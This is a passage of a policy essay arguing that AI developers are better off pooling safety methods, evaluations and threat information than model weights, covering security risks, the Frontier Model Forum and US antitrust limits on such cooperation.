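None of these studies compares a pool with an exclusive licence. The New Deal study compares pooled technologies with similar unpooled ones, and Galasso and Schankerman compare drugs before and after they entered a pool. The studies can still show whether the conditions that make a pool useful exist for model weights, and those conditions are mostly absent.

A patent pool solves the problem of companies blocking one another with patents. AI developers have trained and released competing models for years without needing one another's permission. Their weights also aren't complements, because a cloud company can sell a good service with one developer's model, and a second model mainly gives its customers more choice. A pool of several developers' weights would therefore resemble the kind of patent pool that raises prices by ending competition.

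Security further weakens the case for sharing weights, because patents are already public, whereas each licence to copy weights adds another holder. If four developers each gave the others a copy of their model, there would be 16 copies to protect instead of four. A thief who broke into the least secure developer would get all four models. A grant-back clause would add to the risk by requiring members to share each improved version too.

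An open pool modelled on the Medicines Patent Pool would at least screen its members, and could admit only hosts that passed a security inspection. But the Medicines Patent Pool's licensing grew much faster than its sales. An unused drug licence does no harm, because the company holding it makes no pills that could be defective. A cloud company that obtained weights but served hardly any customers would still have to guard its copy as carefully as a busy host would. A weights pool would therefore need to deliver the files only when a host was ready to use them, and take them back if the host stopped using them.

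A pool of model weights may be a poor way to slow a race between developers, even though the historical patent pools slowed innovation. The New Deal pools slowed outsiders largely by threatening to sue them for patent infringement, and a pool of weights would give its members no such power over a company that trained its own model. The sewing machine pool also suggests that restricting the best technology can shift effort to substitutes. In AI, those would include open-weight models, which are harder to supervise.

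### What developers could pool

Safety methods, tests and threat information suit a pool much better than model weights do. One company's filter, another's monitoring technique and a third's list of fraudulent accounts are more useful together, as complementary patents are. Most of this can also be shared without giving anyone a working copy of a dangerous model.

| What members share | Main benefit | Main risk |
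|---|---|---|
| Weights | More hosts and more choice for customers | Theft, misuse and weaker competition |
| Safety methods | Each developer avoids repeating the others' work | Some methods also make models more capable |
| Evaluation tools | Results become comparable | Developers train on the tests or share blind spots |
| Threat information | An attacker banned by one company can't simply move to the next | Leaks of customers' data, or of instructions for an attack |

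The table also suggests that the right audience depends on what is being shared. Safety methods that reveal little about building a stronger model don't need a pool, because the developer can publish them. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic released Petri, an evaluation tool that uses AI models to probe other models for misbehaviour. Anyone can use it, including small developers that no industry body would have invited. A closed group with careful rules makes sense for tests of biological weapons skills, which may contain dangerous questions, and for newly discovered ways around safeguards, which people could exploit until developers fix them.

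The closest thing to such a group is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats to them and capabilities that cause concern. It also published technical reports that year on how developers test for and limit dangerous capabilities. The members share sensitive information in confidence, so outsiders can't tell how much they have shared or whether it prevented any harm.

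Individual companies have also chosen to share safety information, as when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and when Anthropic warned others about distillation campaigns. A developer would have less reason to disclose an embarrassing flaw in its own safeguards, even if rivals' models might have the same flaw.

Compulsory sharing would close that gap but could bring back the weakness of grant-back clauses. Suppose a new monitoring method costs $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of five developers, or $20 million in total. A developer that paid for it alone would lose $6 million, so it might wait for someone else to do the work. If the five split the cost, each would pay $2 million for something worth $4 million. A pool for safety methods should therefore jointly fund some research as well as collect the results.

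### Antitrust limits

Developers that share safety information are also competitors, and US antitrust law applies to them as it did to the carmakers. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission warned in 2007 that members of a pool might use it to exchange sensitive information about prices, marketing or research. In 2014 the agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and reveals little about prices or business plans. A list of fraudulent accounts or a description of a new attack should be treated similarly. Plans for the next model, customer lists and the cost of running a safeguard are much riskier to exchange.

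The 1982 terms for the carmakers are a reasonable starting point for an AI agreement. Under similar terms, developers could research safeguards together but could not agree on when to install them. Each member should be free to publish its own safety findings without the others' approval, since a veto over announcements was the most troubling part of the 1955 agreement. A regulator should receive copies of any clause that restricts publication.

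The hardest case is an agreement to hold back a dangerous model. If two developers each fear that the other will release first, a joint promise to finish testing could make both more careful. But it would also be an agreement between competitors to delay a product, which is close to what the government accused the carmakers of doing. Delaying a dangerous model would improve safety, unlike the carmakers' alleged delay of a safeguard, but an antitrust authority could not easily tell a sincere safety delay from one meant to protect sales of existing models. Developers that wanted such a pause would face less legal risk if a government required it or approved it in advance.
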